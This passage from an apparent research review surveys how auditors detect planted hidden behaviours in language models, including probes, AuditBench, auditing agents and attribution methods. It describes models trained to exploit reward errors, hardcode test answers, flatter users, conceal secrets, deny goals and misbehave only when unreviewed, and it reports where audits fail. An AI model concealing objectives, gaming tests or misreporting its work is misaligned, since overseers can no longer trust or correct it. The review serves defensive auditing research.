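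On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether those methods did nearly as well as a probe trained on the truth. On a dataset of computer programs that might pass their tests despite being wrong, no method gave a substantial improvement. The underlying model predicted the test results poorly, so it may have lacked the necessary knowledge. No AI tampered with anything in these experiments, because the researchers constructed every fake positive.

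### "Quirky" language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

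In the hardest test, probes trained on Alice's easy questions, where people could check the answers, were applied to Bob's hard ones. On those questions, a probe trained on Bob's answers predicted the truth with an average AUC of 0.53. A probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best probe transferred from Alice to Bob reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between those two figures. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe closed 89% of the gap.

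The choice of layer to probe made a large difference. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. They could measure this improvement using Alice's questions alone.

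They also compared the directions found by different probes. One simple probe uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. Changing the activations along that direction affected the models' output far more than changing them along the directions from more elaborate probes. An engineer who wants to patch a candidate error estimate might therefore do better with the simple direction, even if another predicts the error more accurately.

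Training required these models to represent the truth, because their answers depended on it whenever Alice's name appeared. A robot trained only to brake at a reading of 8 can do so without representing the true distance. Success on quirky models is therefore weak evidence that probes will find the truth in a policy whose training never required it.

Mallen and colleagues also trained anomaly detectors, which learn what activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flag anything unusual. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. However, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a detector could do this by flagging any name other than Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and used different names for training and testing.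 Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task they compared except modular addition.

With the new names, one detector that also received unlabelled test examples had an average AUC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B but 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, it was slightly better at flagging Bob-like prompts when both characters would give the same answer (0.81) than when their answers differed (0.77), so it was evidently responding to something other than false answers. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

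Even when a model has hidden knowledge, examining its activations may not be the most effective way to uncover it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They compared methods that used the models' internals with methods that used only their text. In every setting, the most effective method was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which revealed the secret without access to the internals.

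## How well do the methods find behaviour that was planted on purpose?

Cywiński and colleagues could tell which method worked best because they had put the secrets into the models themselves. Nobody knows why an ordinary policy behaves as it does, so researchers can measure a test's error rate only on policies whose behaviour has a known cause. The simplest way to get such policies is to plant the behaviour. Language models with planted behaviour are called model organisms.

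A method should also be tested on policies without the planted behaviour, because testing it only on policies that have the behaviour doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a test flags 90% of the policies that compensate for an error and 30% of those that don't. If one policy in ten compensates, then out of every 100 policies the test flags 9 that compensate and 27 that don't, so only a quarter of the flagged policies compensate.

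### A blind audit and its automated successors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to satisfy the supposed biases of reward models, and it went on to satisfy biases that its training had never rewarded. The planted behaviour was therefore a general tendency to exploit reward errors, and the researchers also trained the model to conceal it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

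There were three kinds of method. The first was behavioural testing, which means putting the model in many situations and checking for odd responses. The second was searching the training data for documents that could have taught the model such responses. The third used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can inspect and label them.

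Three successes out of four is weak evidence about how often such an audit works, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes language-model agents that can repeat it from the same starting point. A single agent with tools for conversation, interpretability and data analysis found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early guesses, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

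In one successful run, an agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning the game. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

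A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. A third agent searched for problems that the researchers had not specified. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to review.

### Detection rates across many planted behaviours

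AuditBench contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or hardcoding the answers to impossible programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in half of the models with transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it, and in the other half with synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess. They trained some only to imitate evasive answers, and others with KTO, a stricter procedure that also penalised confessions.

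An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it named ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
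| Completing a reply that the agent began, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and to imitate evasive answers, but in 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and with KTO. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on the second.

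Some tools failed even though they had picked up the right evidence. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Pushing models towards honesty did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead of the planted behaviour.

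These are detection rates, and they don't measure false positives. Nine wrong guesses and one right one still counted as a success, and every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour to find.

### False alarms on clean models

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) measured how an auditor judges a model with no planted behaviour. The auditor, another language model, read up to 50 answers to questions such as what made the model different from other assistants, then either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none.

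The auditor described the planted behaviour exactly in 62% of its attempts on 14 AuditBench models when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. But when it read the original Llama model's answers under the same instructions, it correctly concluded that nothing was hidden in only 8% of attempts. Two gentler sets of instructions raised this to 49% and 53%, so the auditor was still wrong about the original model roughly half the time.

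Most of the false alarms concerned the same vague goal, maximising user engagement, which the clean model tended to make up when pressed. An auditor could learn to discount that goal, but only after someone had tested a clean model and seen these false alarms.

Clean models are most useful when they closely match the planted ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models for each of five behaviours. They trained one to misbehave, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious risks, only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They trained the other never to misbehave. Ten standard prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack and model, produced the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models of a pair.

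Kane and colleagues then trained every model on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small fraction p of its parameters to change. Their measure is

R = (behaviour after training a fraction p) / (behaviour after training all parameters).

A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it everywhere, so its R should be high even when p is small. With p at 5%, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs.

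The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that an extensive earlier search hadn't found in the model. But the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour to write the examples, and has to choose p well, because training too few parameters teaches the model nothing and training too many removes the difference. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

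### Finding the cause or only the subject

A model that truthfully explains its own behaviour can make any auditing tool seem effective. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this using 720 small language models, each with a planted decision rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car using one to four of ten listed attributes. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

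Getting truthful models to explain themselves gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any internal tool. For models that gave false explanations, the same method gave 73.1%, worse than the 75.0% from looking at the ten decisions alone. The table shows results for models trained to give no explanation. Its last column covers the car-buying models. It gives the share of the variation in a tool's scores that depended on whether an attribute was part of the rule, after controlling for which attribute it was and its value.

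| Tool | Accuracy of predictions | Variation explained by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | – |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 56% |
| Input gradients | 77.9% | 19% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, selected by gradient | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 2% |

The logit lens translates a network's intermediate activations into words. Almost half of the variation in its scores depended on which attribute it was scoring, not on whether that attribute affected the decision. Input gradients measure how much the output would change if an attribute changed slightly, which is the same idea as shifting a robot's readings. Relevance patching refines this approach. The result favours sensitivity tests over tests that only show what a network represents, although the gain was at most about five points.

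### Which training episodes taught the behaviour?

Finding a behaviour doesn't show where it came from. An engineer who suspects compensation may want to know which training runs taught it, so as to check whether the depth estimator was faulty during those runs. Training-data attribution tries to answer such questions. Most methods use gradients, the directions in which examples push a network's parameters during training. If g_episode is the push from one training episode and g_behaviour is the push that would strengthen the behaviour, a simple score is

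score = g_episode · g_behaviour.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses a score of this kind during reinforcement learning. The method compares each episode's push with one computed from good worked solutions, and discards episodes that push the other way. This usually produced more accurate models than ordinary training on the same reasoning tasks. The improvement shows that the filter is useful, but not that a score can identify which episodes taught a particular behaviour.

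*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution methods on a behaviour whose cause was planted. The study's software, BehaviorTrace, trains a small language model to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Ten worked examples first give the model a weak association between the two words. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm from the random-reward experiments, then strengthens it. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, a randomly chosen half of the answers are eligible for a large bonus, which they receive if they contain "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the answers that received the bonus.

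In a similar earlier experiment, Nautiyal checked that these answers were a cause of the behaviour by retraining without them. The share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random had no effect.

Nautiyal scored each method by using it to rank all the training answers, then calculating what share of the top N had received the bonus, where N is the total number of answers that received it. The results come from three training runs with different random seeds.

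| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The targeted methods' results are less impressive when compared with the second row. Ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

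This happens because GRPO learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, they contribute no gradient. The planted bonus created differences, so steps with large gradients were often steps with bonuses. When Nautiyal compared only the early steps in which the model had learned something, every method fell to within about 0.03 of chance, and so did a random ranking. The methods had identified when the model was learning, but not which answers taught it the word. They could hardly have distinguished between answers in the same step, because those answers shared one gradient in this analysis.

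Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from a saved version of each model. This revealed a second confound. By that point, 82–93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so the model was unlikely to give an answer without it. Ranking answers by their average log-probability under the model identified those with the word at least as well as any gradient method did in the same sample. In the seed 2 sample, the AUC was 0.724 for log-probability and 0.669 for the main gradient method.

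After Nautiyal controlled for this, the direction of the gradient had AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and its size had AUCs of 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Direction therefore worked on the second and third seeds, and size on the first and third. With a fresh sample of answers from the seed 1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, indistinguishable from chance. A researcher with a single run and a single sample could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't.

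One signal did appear on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient from the nonsense word alone, instead of the whole answer, and compared it with two versions of the target. One came from places where the word occurred in the model's real answers, and the other from an artificial reply that began with the word.

| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word in real answers | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
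| Word at the start of an artificial reply | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The values are cosines, so 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The artificial target used the same word and didn't align, so the context matters as well as the word. The signal probably vanishes in a whole answer because the word is such a small part of it. The result doesn't identify the episodes that taught the word, and Nautiyal calls it a lead, not a validated method. The approach may not help with behaviour spread across many actions, such as a robot's braking. In this case, a plain text search for "QZXBT" would also have found most of the right answers.

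### Does success on planted behaviour carry over?

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small language models, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often with each one. They then looked for the habits with several tools that examine a model's internals, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

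With this tool, an investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked it into the data for one stage of the model's original training. The last case is the most like compensation, because a policy learns to compensate from the same data as the rest of its task. Detection rates from narrow, separate training are therefore probably too optimistic.

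One reason is that planting can leave clues unrelated to the behaviour. *Believe It or Not* (2025) warns that asking a model about surprising beliefs can expose facts planted with synthetic documents, and recommends not describing those facts as surprising in the documents. The scripted Wordle hackers' unfamiliar words may have been such a clue.

Planting can also make detection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. They then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help in recovering its rule. The logit lens may therefore have performed poorly in Pando partly because the planting damaged the models.

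Auditors of language models also face difficulties that an engineer testing for compensation wouldn't. Many of the models with planted behaviour were trained to conceal it, and the auditors didn't know what to look for. Robots aren't trained to hide their braking rules, and an engineer who knows that an estimator reads 20% too low can predict the size and direction of the correction.

Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model that had a planted behaviour with the same model before the behaviour was planted. A robot that learned to brake while using a faulty estimator has no earlier version that could brake without correcting for the estimator's errors. The engineer would have to train one separately for comparison, and it would differ in other ways too.

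### A planted test for compensation

None of these studies planted compensation for an upstream error, but their methods suggest how to do it. Researchers would train many simulated robots with estimators whose errors are known, then ask auditors to classify each robot as compensating or not without seeing the training records. Every robot should stop correctly in ordinary use, so that auditors can't classify the robots by how well they drive.

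| Estimator during training | Braking distance rewarded in training | Estimator during the audit | True braking distance | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads 20% short | 10 m | Reads 20% short | 10 m | Compensates for short readings |
| Reads 10% long | 10 m | Reads 10% long | 10 m | Compensates for long readings |
| Accurate | 10 m | Accurate | 10 m | Doesn't compensate |
| Accurate | 8 m | Reads 20% short | 10 m | Doesn't compensate |

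The robots should learn their corrections by practising the braking task rather than by copying demonstrations of compensation, because copying might leave the kind of clues that make planted behaviour in language models easy to find. The researchers should use several training methods and check that the groups drive equally well in other respects. They should also confirm the cause, as Nautiyal did, by retraining some robots without the estimator's error and checking that the correction disappears.

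The last row describes the transplanted robot, which behaves exactly like the robot in the first row if the reading is its only input. If auditors can distinguish the two robots by examining the finished networks, they may have found a real difference in how the networks compute the rule, or only a trace of the training procedure. Trying the same method on robots trained with a different procedure would help determine which. A second group of auditors could also receive the training code and retrain each robot with a repaired estimator, which would show how much access to the code helps.

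For each robot, the auditors would state the probability that it compensates and estimate the size of the correction. Another group would see only the logs, so that the researchers could measure how much the other tests add. The researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately for each row, because a method might identify every accurate estimator correctly and still misclassify every transplanted robot.

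The number of controls limits what the test can show. If the auditors flag none of 60 robots that don't compensate, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. The 60 robots need separate training runs, since copies of a single robot would only show that the auditors classify that robot correctly.
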